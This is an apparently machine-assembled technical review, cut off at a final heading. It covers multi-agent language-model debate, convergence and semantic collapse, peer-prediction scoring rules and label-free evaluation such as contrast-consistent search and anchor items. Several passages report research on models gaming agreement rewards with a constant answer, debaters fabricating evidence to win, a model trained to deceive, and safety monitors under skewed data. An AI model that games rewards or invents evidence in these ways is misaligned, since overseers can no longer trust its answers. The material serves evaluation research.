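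Suppose two agents are checking a solution that is as likely as not to contain a mistake. One finds evidence that is four times as likely if there is a mistake, and the other finds evidence that is twice as likely if there is none. Together, the two pieces of evidence give odds of two to one that there is a mistake. If the first agent withdraws its evidence to reach agreement, a judge who relies on what remains will put the odds at two to one that there is no mistake.

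Chen and colleagues had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's work. Debates that aimed at consensus did about as well as the average of the two models. When the models initially disagreed, which side won had little to do with which side was right. Asking the models to add missing evidence and check each other's claims worked better for all four pairs tested repeatedly. The improvement was only 0.6 to 2.6 points on a 100-point score that gives most weight to finding every error.

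Preserving disagreement is not enough. When Chen and colleagues assigned the agents opposing sides and told them to win, the results were far worse than in consensus debates because the agents invented evidence and overstated their cases. The proof about the ideal judge assumes the judge can weigh every message correctly, which real judge models often can't do.

Developers sometimes try to create useful disagreement by giving copies of one model different roles. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) gave three copies of Qwen2.5-14B the roles of methodical solver, sceptical verifier and concise expert, and compared their reasoning on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The average cosine similarity between two copies' reasoning was 0.888. The effective rank was 2.17, where 1 means the vectors representing the three texts all point in the same direction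 and 3 means they have nothing in common.

The figures don't support Patel's conclusion that the three copies provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Texts about the same problem share its numbers and vocabulary, and even replies with different ideas had a similarity of about 0.7 in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues. The effective rank also depends on the formula. Three texts with similarities of 0.888 have 93% of their combined squared length along a single direction, and an effective rank calculated from squared lengths would be about 1.4. Changing the embedding model raised the similarity to 0.908. The measurements show that the roles changed the reasoning less than their names suggest, but the number of independent votes depends on how often the copies make the same errors.

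### Conventions with no right answer

On some tasks, the only goal is to agree, and no answer is better than another. In a naming game, two agents at a time each choose a name from a list and earn a reward if their choices match. They remember some of their past rounds but never see the whole group. Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of language-model agents play this game, and each group settled on a shared name without central coordination. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents showed no initial preference.

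Work published in 2026 calls one cause of such agreement memetic drift, after genetic drift, the random spread of gene variants in a population. One agent picks a name by chance, other agents treat that choice as evidence of what the group prefers, and their own choices add to the evidence. The group reliably reaches a consensus, but on an arbitrary name.

A simpler copying process shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose five agents each start with a random choice from ten names, and in every round each agent copies the previous choice of a random group member, possibly itself. Any two agents have a one-in-five chance of copying the same member, so the chance that their names differ falls by a fifth each round. The agreement rate starts at 0.10 and reaches about 0.90 after ten rounds and 0.99 after twenty. Each name still has a 10% chance of winning, so unanimity does not indicate how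 good the winning name is. With 24 agents, agreement is slower and reaches only about 0.41 after ten rounds.

A small preference can decide the outcome in a large group. Suppose two names remain, each used by half of the agents, and agents are 5% more likely to copy one than the other. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the favoured name a 56% chance of winning among five agents and a 99% chance among 100. Repeating the experiment with new groups can therefore separate luck from bias, because groups with the same bias keep settling on the same name, rather than on different names as they would by luck.

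In a naming game, any name works once everyone uses it, so neither outcome is a failure. Such a consensus becomes a problem when people read it as a judgement. If a group of agents has to choose between two equally plausible diagnoses, the same copying process will lead them all to the same one.

### Where open conversations settle

Open conversations can settle into stable patterns even though they have no right answer and no reward for matching. In the best-known case, conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4 drifted from philosophy to gratitude and symbols, a pattern Anthropic described in May 2025 as a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system approaches from many starting points. According to Ko and Geiping, later analyses of the transcripts confirmed that these phases occurred consistently, but the cause remains poorly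 understood.

Ko and Geiping tested seven models for model-specific attractors in debates where one instance supported a position and the other opposed it. They compared embeddings of the replies after subtracting the average for each topic to make differences between models stand out. When two instances of the same model debated, their replies started in a region shared by all the models and gradually moved to one typical of that model.

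One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weaker than it looks. To show that the end regions are separate, they divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. They count any value above 1 as separation, and their values range from 1.50 to 4.08. But this ratio can't fall below 1, and two models with identical end regions would score 2. Better evidence is that repeated runs ended in similar regions, and that the models still moved apart in conversations where neither instance had to take a side.

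Conversations between copies ended in recognisably different ways depending on the model. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for traits such as agreement and rebuttal. Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement with its own copy and Grok 4.1 scored 0.12, although the copies had opposing roles in both cases. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself. How often two copies agree may therefore reflect the model's conversational habits more than the strength of the arguments.

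Different models also influenced each other. In mixed pairs, the distance between the final replies was 24% smaller on average than when each model talked to itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards the regions where its partners usually ended up, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way.

These end states are characteristic rather than degenerate, since the replies still varied with the topic. Claude Opus 4's final exchanges come much closer to degenerate output, because their vocabulary shrank severely and they had lost most of their connection to the philosophical discussion. However, they weren't failed answers to a question, since nobody had set a task.

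In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations with no assigned topic. Three instances of a model talked for 1,000 rounds, and they repeated this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers measured how far the meaning of each ten-round stretch had moved from that of the first, as 1 minus the cosine similarity.

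The conversations kept adding new words but did not move far in meaning. In the last 500 rounds, their average distance from the opening was only 0.19. Separate conversations also remained fairly similar to one another. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched with the model conversations by topic and length, moved 0.14 further from their openings.

Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, but the conversations narrowed only slightly over time. A score for the variety of meanings within a stretch of conversation, with a maximum of 1, fell by just 0.02 from the early to the late rounds. People and models differed by 0.31 on a similar score. The two comparisons used different samples, but they suggest that the models' conversations were narrow from the beginning and stayed that way.

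The end states again depended on the model. All four models in one analysis asked more questions as the conversation went on, but they moved in different directions on other scales, such as individualism versus collectivism. A program trained to recognise the models could still identify them late in the conversations. This study provides little evidence about the effect of topic because its main conversations had no topic.

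Two attempts to increase variety show that such measurements can mislead. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary 36-fold, but its output's average distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The text was probably close to random, and long stretches of random text tend to get similar embeddings. In another test, the researchers trained a model to produce more diverse output, and its separate conversations became more different. But each had degenerated into repeating its own string of nonsense, so low agreement between conversations can also come from degenerate output.

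### Small biases, imitation and missing input

These patterns may arise because small biases accumulate. If each instance replies slightly more warmly than its partner, a mild tendency can dominate a long conversation. An increase of 5% per reply would multiply the warmth more than fourfold over 30 replies. This explanation fits the steady progression of the Claude Opus 4 conversations. It also fits Ko and Geiping's finding that models passed on their habits, since Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment on the conversation more often.

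But accumulation doesn't always continue to an extreme. When Ko and Geiping gave the instances no side to defend, their opinions settled at levels typical of each model instead of becoming ever stronger. Kong and colleagues reduced one model's tendency to please its partner by 58%, but the conversations stayed just as narrow. Conversations between models with fewer safety restrictions also stayed just as narrow. Flattery and safety training are therefore unlikely to be necessary for the narrowness, but these results don't rule out other small biases as causes.

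A second explanation is that models imitate their context. The longer a conversation has followed a pattern, the more examples of it the next reply can draw on. Kong and colleagues looked for this in Llama-3-8B by studying induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely. The model's top prediction was the text that had followed before in 61% of the 759 cases where these heads were active. The effect grew slightly as the conversation went on. This shows that the model has a mechanism for repeating itself, but doesn't prove that the mechanism causes the narrowness.

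Imitation has one clear advantage over mutual flattery as an explanation, because it doesn't need a partner. When Kong and colleagues let a single instance continue from its own text, the meaning of the text levelled off in a similar way. Ko and Geiping cite a related result in which a model that kept paraphrasing a text ended up alternating between two versions.

The third explanation is that nothing new enters the conversation. Instances in a closed loop have only their training and what they have already written, while people bring news, memories and expert knowledge to a discussion. This difference could explain why the Reddit discussions moved further, but the comparison can't isolate the cause, because people on Reddit also differ from one another far more than three copies of a model do.

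Kong and colleagues tested one kind of outside input by adding random disturbances every 30 rounds, and found no lasting increase in the variety of the conversations. Random text is a poor substitute for information, so a better test would compare it with relevant new facts of the same length. In a debate, these could be a search result or a calculation that the agents receive before they revise their answers. Hu recommends adding evidence at that point, although the peers' answers in those experiments included none.

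These explanations can all be true at once. A small bias can start a pattern, imitation can maintain it, and without outside input, nothing may interrupt it. Their relative importance probably differs between cases. Imitation alone would preserve whatever pattern came first, so it doesn't explain why so many Claude Opus 4 conversations ended the same way. That requires a bias shared by all the instances, although chance can decide which name wins in a naming game.

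## Measures that expose answers which ignore the question

A model that answers 1 to every problem collects the full agreement reward. Economists working on peer prediction faced the same difficulty with people. They wanted to reward honest reports that nobody can check, such as whether a restaurant was noisy, so they based each person's pay on how their report compared with someone else's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005, and later researchers found ways to ensure that people who always give the same report earn nothing.

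### Why paying for matches favours a constant report

The simplest scheme pays two people whenever their reports match. Suppose two diners both find a restaurant noisy 40% of the time, both find it quiet 30% of the time, and disagree the other 30%. These probabilities come from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016). Honest diners match 70% of the time, but diners who always report "noisy" match every time. Neither can gain by being the only one to switch to honesty, so the constant report is an equilibrium, and it pays more than honesty. Economists call this equilibrium uninformative because the reports don't depend on what anyone observed.

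Redesigning the payments for a single question doesn't solve the problem. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that covers the case where two people each choose between two possible reports. In that case, any scheme that collects only those reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

Paying people for matching answers can give them a reason to lie even when the other person is honest. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scheme works only if what a person observed is also the most likely observation for their peer. If most restaurants are quiet, a diner who found one noisy may still expect the other diner to have found it quiet, and would then be more likely to be paid for reporting "quiet".

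Experiments with people have produced conflicting results on how often this happens. One study that found no problem allowed many possible reports, which makes it harder to coordinate on one. Models trained on majority votes don't have this difficulty, because each update changes all the instances at once.

### Subtracting agreement across questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013 that uses several questions. Two people earn a point for matching on a shared question, but lose a point if one person's report on a second question matches the other's report on a third. They don't know in advance which questions will serve which purpose. The average payment is:

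score = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions

Shnayder and colleagues give an example with four questions. Both people report 1 on question B. The first person also reports 0 on A, and the second reports 0 on C and 1 on D. The first person's report on A matches the second's report on C but not on D, so the average penalty is 0.5 and the payment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both people had reported 1 on every question, the payment would have been 1 − 1 = 0. By the same rule, the honest diners earn 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 on average, and the constant diners earn nothing.

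For two instances of one model, agreement across questions is the sum of the squared overall answer frequencies. The solver that is right 70% of the time agrees with its copy on 52% of four-option questions. If the right answers are spread evenly over the options, it gives each letter a quarter of the time, so its agreement across questions is 0.25 and its score is 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27. The model that always picks A scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that picks A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time, whatever the question, agrees with its copy as often as the solver does, but it also scores 0 because its agreement across questions is 0.52 too.

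When there are two possible answers and two people's answers tend to match, no other strategy scores as high as honesty, except when both people consistently swap the two labels. With more than two possible answers, the guarantee also requires that observing one answer makes every other answer less likely for the peer. This is plausible for "Does this animal swim, fly or walk?" but not for grades, because if one grader would give an essay 1 out of 5, the next grader is also more likely to give it a 2.

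Suppose two graders always agree on which half of the essays are good and give those a 3. Each gives the other half 1s and 2s equally often, and they match on 60% of those essays. If they grade honestly, they earn their agreement rate minus the rate expected by chance, which is 0.80 − 0.375 = 0.425. If they give every weak essay a 1, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. They therefore earn more by discarding a distinction they could partly make. Shnayder and colleagues found this kind of overlap between neighbouring grades in 325,523 assessments from online courses. A language model could gain in the same way by replacing specific answers with a vaguer one.

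Their solution, Correlated Agreement, counts two different reports as a match if the pair appears more often on the same question than across questions. Grades of 1 and 2 would then match, honest graders would also earn 0.5, and merging would no longer give an advantage. The designer must know which pairs are related in this way, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) points out, or estimate the relationships from many reports.

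A correction can also remove too much. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, describes a failed attempt to design a scheme for honest grading. The score used a statistic independent of what the grader had observed, so a constant grade did at least as well as an honest one. The method's internal reviewer rejected the design for this reason.

### Kappa and mutual information

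Cohen's kappa, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used to compare models on random strings, divides the same difference by its largest possible value. For the solver, that gives 0.27 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.36. For the model that always picks A, both the difference and the divisor are zero, so kappa is undefined, and an evaluation that drops undefined values would leave out the model that it is most important to flag.

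Mutual information, which Wang, Gui and colleagues used to detect template collapse, makes the same comparison with entropies: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where X is the question and Y is the answer. The solver's pooled answers have an entropy of 2 bits, and its answers to a single question have an entropy of 1.36 bits, so its mutual information is 0.64 bits. Because the formula involves no division, it also works for the constant answerer, whose mutual information is 0 − 0 = 0.

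The table compares these measures for five models on a four-option test with evenly spread right answers:

| Model | Same question | Across questions | Difference | Kappa | Information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver, right 70% of the time | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Always A | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| A 70% of the time, whatever the question | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
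| A on 99% of questions, B on the other 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Right on 60% of questions, A on the rest | 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |

Kappa is misleading for the fourth model, which has almost completely collapsed. The model always gives B to the same few questions, so its instances never disagree and kappa is 1. Any model that never varies its answer to a given question gets a kappa of 1, unless it gives the same answer to every question. The difference and the mutual information are close to zero for the fourth model, as they should be.

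The last model is a harder case. It can solve 60% of the questions and defaults to A on the others, which makes it right 70% of the time, like the solver. If it guessed at random instead of defaulting, its accuracy would be the same but its score would fall from 0.63 to 0.45. A default can raise the score even after the subtraction because the model answers A mainly on questions it can't solve, so its answer still depends on the question. These measures are reliable for complete collapse, but they can reward partial collapse. Reporting the two agreement rates separately is safer than reporting only their difference.

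### Two cheap checks

Sampling every question repeatedly takes a lot of compute, but two useful checks need only one answer per question. The first is the share of questions that get the most common answer. If that share is m, agreement across questions lies between m² and m, so a share of 0.9 means agreement of at least 0.81. Ye and colleagues' model began to answer 1 to nearly every problem, and comparing this share with its value at the start of training would have revealed the collapse without an answer key.

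The other check counts distinct answers in a batch. Thirty AIME answers drawn at random from 0 to 999 would include between 29 and 30 different numbers on average, so a batch with only three needs an explanation. The count is less useful on multiple-choice tests, where a batch of 100 questions will usually contain all four letters even if 90 answers are A. The count also grows with batch size, so comparisons need batches of equal size.

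Neither check detects random guessing, which produces varied answers unrelated to the questions. An evaluator needs at least two answers to the same question to detect it.

Zhang and colleagues turn the first check into a payment rule for yes/no answers. They fix how many times each person can give each answer and randomly flip any excess before comparing people. Two people who answer "yes" to all 100 questions would normally match every time. If the limit is 50, the rule changes a random half of each person's answers to "no", and they match only about half the time.

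### How many samples the measures need

Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. With one sample per question, the estimated entropy within each question is zero, so even random guessing on a long four-option test appears to carry nearly 2 bits of information about the question. With ten samples on each of ten questions, random guessing appears to carry about 0.2 bits, almost a third of the solver's true value. An evaluator can estimate this error by shuffling the answers among the questions and repeating the calculation.

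In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) study which measures of mutual information can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of samples. They use "mutual information" broadly, for any measure that is zero for unrelated reports and never rises when someone scrambles or merges their reports. The standard measure has no unbiased estimate from any fixed number of samples. With three or fewer pairs of reports, only the trivial measure that is always zero has one. With four or five pairs of yes/no reports, exactly one measure does, up to scale. The difference between the two agreement rates can be estimated without bias from fewer questions, but it isn't mutual information in this sense, because the graders could raise it by merging grades.

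Yuqing Kong's determinant score is the measure that works with four pairs of reports. It divides the questions into two groups and counts how often each pair of reports occurs in each group. If a group has two questions, and both judges say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, the table of counts has rows 1, 0 and 0, 1, and its determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. The score is the product of the two groups' determinants. A judge who always says "yes" leaves a row of zeros in both tables, so the score is zero whatever the other judge does.

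*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this score to language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. The judges come from different base models, and each adjusts its verdicts to increase its determinant score with the others. A majority of the judges then gives feedback to the model that wrote the answer. On tests including ARC, MMLU and GPQA, the method improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods. But the method also keeps the judges close to a starting policy assumed to be truthful, so the score alone may not explain the improvement.

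Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, gets around the limit by letting the number of samples vary. The method needs only one model, which it runs repeatedly:

1. Run the model on a question and keep the answer.
2. Run it again on the same question. If the answers don't match, the score is −1.
3. If they match, run it on randomly chosen new questions until one of them produces the same answer. The score is the number of new questions minus 1.

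The solver matches itself 52% of the time and then needs four new questions on average to match again, so its expected score is 0.52 × 3 − 0.48 = 1.08. A constant answerer always matches on the first new question, so it scores 0. A random guesser also scores 0 on average (0.25 × 3 − 0.75). The solver needs only about four runs per trial.

The average score equals a version of mutual information between the question and the answer, which differs from the information that two runs share. Robertson illustrates the difference with a hidden bit that each run reports with some chance of error. If the chance is 10%, one report carries 0.53 bits about the hidden bit, but two reports carry only 0.32 bits about each other. A score based on comparing two runs would therefore understate how much each run depends on its input.

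This version has the same weakness as kappa when a model is close to collapse. The model that answers A to 99% of questions and B to the rest has an expected score of 1, almost as high as the solver's. Nearly all of that score comes from rare trials that start with a B and then need about 100 new questions to reach another B. Robertson also gives a second scoring rule, which estimates ordinary mutual information and would give this model only 0.08 bits. The work is theoretical, with most of its results checked by computer, and it assumes that the model's behaviour stays fixed and its runs are independent.

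### Measuring information in free text

Exact matches are too rare in free text for these methods, so researchers ask a language model how much one reply helps it predict another. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used this idea to score reviews of academic work. Their measure, GEM, compares a review x with another review y of the same paper:

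score = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

The second review doesn't have to be good. It only has to contain some information about the paper.

Reviews also share style and subject matter, so GPT-4o first rewrote them in a standard form. A stricter version, GEM-S, also gave the predicting model the reviewed paper's abstract, so that only information beyond the abstract counted. On about 180 student reviews graded by an instructor, the rank correlation between score and grade was 0.30 without rewriting, 0.43 with it and 0.48 with the abstract. Asking GPT-4o to grade the reviews directly did slightly better (0.54).

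Direct grading failed a different test, in which Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews of 300 conference papers with reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts alone. GPT-4o's grades rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while the GEM-S scores fell by 0.57. These models are now old, so the size of the gap is only of historical interest. GPT-4o gave higher grades to reviews that in effect ignored the question, since they sounded competent but said little that required reading the paper.

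*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies nearly the same formula to answers from language models. One participant's answer serves as the source and another's as the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target with and without seeing the source. The source's score is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities.

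In the training experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, using 50,000 misleading answers. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subject areas, and they scored the answers without an answer key. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

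The score is much less reliable for evaluating individual answers. Its correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, which means that correct answers tended to get lower scores from the larger expert. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome, but that can't fully explain them. If half of the answers were right and a normally distributed score separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would still be about 0.8. Averages over whole subjects had correlations of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers recommend choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers.

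The score also depends on the other participants. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones. With a smaller expert, deceptive participants still scored lower when there were one or two of them, and results were mixed when there were three.

Unlike the multi-question scheme, both text measures subtract what a language model would have predicted anyway, rather than what the participants usually say, so they can reward a stock reply. Suppose every participant answers every question with "This is a complex issue with many perspectives." A predicting model that hasn't seen this habit gives the sentence a low probability at first and a very high one after reading an identical copy, so the reply earns a high score. Qiu and colleagues prove that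 honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium when the predicting models' probabilities fit the participants' answers, but an off-the-shelf model's probabilities don't account for a new stock reply. Xu and colleagues found that adding meaningless sentences did not raise scores, but they added them to only one of the two reviews, so the test doesn't show what happens when both contain the same sentence.

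The Peer Truth Serum, an older scheme, has the same weakness with simple reports. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, matching answers earn more points if they are expected to be rare, and the expected frequencies are fixed in advance. If "noisy" has an expected frequency of 5%, two people who always report it would earn 20 points every time, while honest people could average at most 2 points on a yes/no question.

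Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, show a language model two replies and ask whether both respond to the same source, such as the same document. Some pairs do, and others are shuffled so that they don't. If the model labels 80% of the real pairs and 30% of the shuffled ones "same", the score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This is the Dasgupta-Ghosh score with a language model deciding what counts as a match. Stock replies look equally similar in real and shuffled pairs, so they score zero.

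The researchers altered replies to mislead the evaluator, then tested how well this method separates pairs of faithful replies from pairs that include a problematic one. Given one pair of each kind, the method ranked them correctly 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for models that judged quality directly and 50% by chance. However, Robertson and Koyejo warn that replies can gain from unhelpful overlap. Two summaries that only repeat a document's title would be easy to match.

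### Labels that have to fit together

A constant answer can also score best when a model labels a whole dataset at once. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that produces training labels without human help. Each item is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a problem, to be labeled True or False. The method searches for labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others.

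Mutual predictability alone can favor giving every claim the same label. Suppose a model shown 99 correct labels predicts the remaining one with an average probability of 0.9, while a model shown 99 labels of True predicts another True with a probability of 0.99. Over 100 claims, the correct labels have a total log-probability of about −15 bits and the constant labels about −1.5 bits, so the constant labels score much higher.

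*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats mutual predictability, which conditions each label on all the others, as an approximation to the joint probability of all the labels that takes less compute. The joint probability conditions each label only on those before it. Using it instead wouldn't solve the problem, because although the first few labels would be harder to predict, a long run of True would still be very easy to continue.

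Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Here α sets the balance between the two terms. Under the rules, two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be True, and "reply A is better than reply B" contradicts "B is better than A". The search starts with about eight randomly labelled claims. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the model's most likely label, repairs any contradictions and checks the score. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape poor early choices.

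The resulting labels were nearly as useful for training as correct ones. Llama 3 models trained on them scored 77.0% at judging solutions to grade-school problems and 90.9% at judging answers from TruthfulQA, versus 78.1% and 92.0% for models trained on correct labels. At choosing the better of two chatbot replies, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels.

Without the contradiction rule, the search rarely gave the same label to every TruthfulQA claim, but it almost always did so for the chatbot replies. The comparison rule is stricter than the one for mathematics. If the data include both "A is better" and "B is better", exactly one should be True, so the claims cannot all get the same label. The mathematics rule forbids labelling every claim True but allows labelling every claim False.

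Consistency can't supply a concept that isn't already salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The consistency method did no better than random guessing.

### When the right answer hardly changes

On some tasks the right answer is almost always the same. If 99% of computer commands are safe, a perfect security monitor labels 99% of them "safe". Its difference score is 0.02 and its mutual information is 0.08 bits, the same as for the nearly collapsed model in the table. If every command is safe, a perfect monitor and one that labels every command "safe" without reading it both score zero, and kappa is undefined for both. A low score therefore indicates collapse only if there is reason to expect varied answers.

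In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how unbalanced data affect methods that learn to separate true claims from false ones without labels. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe commands, every method that learned from them ranked a malicious test command as more suspicious than a safe one at most 75% of the time. A method trained instead on labelled comparisons of numbers did so 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter version.

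Unbalanced data did not always hurt performance. Two methods that look for a direction in the model's internal activations became much worse when given only correct solutions to mathematics problems, but not when given only incorrect ones, which surprised the researchers.

An evaluator can sometimes choose questions so that the right answers vary. Asking both "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than A?" guarantees that the right answers are evenly split between yes and no, whichever reply is better. A monitor could similarly compare pairs of commands in both orders, but the comparisons wouldn't show whether any of the commands are dangerous.

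### Answers that follow the wrong part of the question

It is much easier for a model to give answers that depend on the question than to give correct ones. Suppose a model always picks the longest option on a four-option test, and the longest option is equally often A, B, C or D. Its instances always agree on the same question, and their agreement across different questions is 0.25. The difference is 0.75, kappa is 1 and the mutual information is 2 bits, the same as for a model that gets everything right. A shared error such as the 40 miles in Henry's bike trip also passes these tests, because it depends on the question.

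Canavan and colleagues added a similar distraction to mathematics problems, a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, which suggests that a feature lowers accuracy more when it is more salient to the model. In another test, they used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning.

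Peer prediction has the same problem with people. Two graders who judge essays only by length may agree more often than two who read them carefully, and would then earn more for less work. Gao and others showed in a 2016 paper, cited by Shnayder and colleagues, that people who coordinate on such an unintended signal can do better than honest ones. They suggested checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth.

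## Measures that tell a good consensus from a bad one

Checking some answers against the truth provides information that comparing answers with one another can't. If a bug shifted every answer by one letter (A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A), the solver that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions would give the right letter only 10% of the time. Two instances would still match 52% of the time on the same question and 25% of the time across different questions, so the difference would still be 0.27. Kappa and the mutual information wouldn't change either.

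A measure that uses only which answers match cannot distinguish agreement on a better answer from agreement on a worse one, because swapping the right answer with a wrong one throughout would leave every match in place. The measure also needs information that separates the right answer from the others, such as an answer key for a few questions, the output of a program, or a rule about how the right answer changes when the question does.

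Even a general belief that models are right more often than chance counts as outside information. It would make the shifted solver an unlikely explanation for a score of 0.27. But it doesn't help rule out a shared error, because a model can be right on most questions and still favour a wrong answer on this one.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after failing to improve on voting. They expect progress from tools or human feedback, from verifiers that learn from labelled evidence, and from models with separate training data or objectives. Separate training helps only if it makes the models' mistakes differ, which someone would still have to check.

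### Finding the truth without knowing which side is true

The same ambiguity appears in attempts to read a model's knowledge from its internal activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search, which uses no labelled answers. It turns each yes/no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for each statement and subtracts the average for all statements with the same ending, which removes most of the effect of the final word. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability p that the statement is true, to minimise this loss:

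loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement 0.5, so the second term penalises indecision. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, and so does one that gives "Yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.9. The method can therefore separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is true.

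Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever direction gave the higher accuracy. Their method averaged 71.2% over five models and ten test sets, compared with 67.2% for answers taken from the models' outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. Choosing the better direction inflates the score only slightly, since coin flips scored the same way would average about 52% on 400 questions.

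A few labels are enough to choose the direction. The research group EleutherAI uses labels this way in a related method. If a probe is 71% accurate in the right direction, eleven labelled questions will identify that direction about 93% of the time.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell, in principle, which group is true without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the group it falls into is the false one. This works because swapping true and false changes the rule for "and" but not the rule for negation. The method assumes that the model represents joined statements correctly.

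The loss also leaves open which feature the probe learns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 when it has an odd number, with the opposite values for "No". Its loss would be zero, although the number of letters has nothing to do with which answer is true.

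The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does, using film reviews. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts included the random opinions of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinions instead. Labelled questions would expose this failure too, because a probe that tracks Alice's opinions scores about 50% whichever way its output is read. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several such methods with each other and with training on easier labelled tasks, but this only partly solved the problem.

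### Anchor items

An anchor item is a test question with an independently known answer, mixed in with questions that have none. Accuracy on the anchors can tell a good consensus from a bad one because it depends on which answers are right. Ten anchors are enough to distinguish the solver from its shifted version with few errors. If the test requires four correct answers to pass, the solver fails about 1% of the time and the shifted solver passes about 1% of the time.

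Similar systems require many more. To tell an accuracy of p₁ from an accuracy of p₂, the number of anchors is approximately:

n ≈ z² × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a 1% chance of error in each direction, z is 2.33, and telling 70% from 60% takes about 490 anchors. If a 5% chance of error is acceptable, z is 1.645 and about 240 are enough. A small set of anchors can therefore detect a disaster, but choosing between two good systems can take hundreds.

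To test whether unanimous answers are reliable, an evaluator must count only the anchors on which the samples are unanimous. If the answers to 59 such anchors are all right, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of unanimous answers are wrong. If the samples are unanimous on only half of the questions, finding 59 takes about 118 anchors in total.

All of this assumes that the anchors resemble the other questions. They often don't, because people are more likely to know the answers to easy questions. Anchors from public tests may also have appeared in the model's training data. The safest approach is to draw questions at random from those without answers and pay experts to answer them. This fails when the experts can't answer them or make the same mistake as the model.

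### Changing the question

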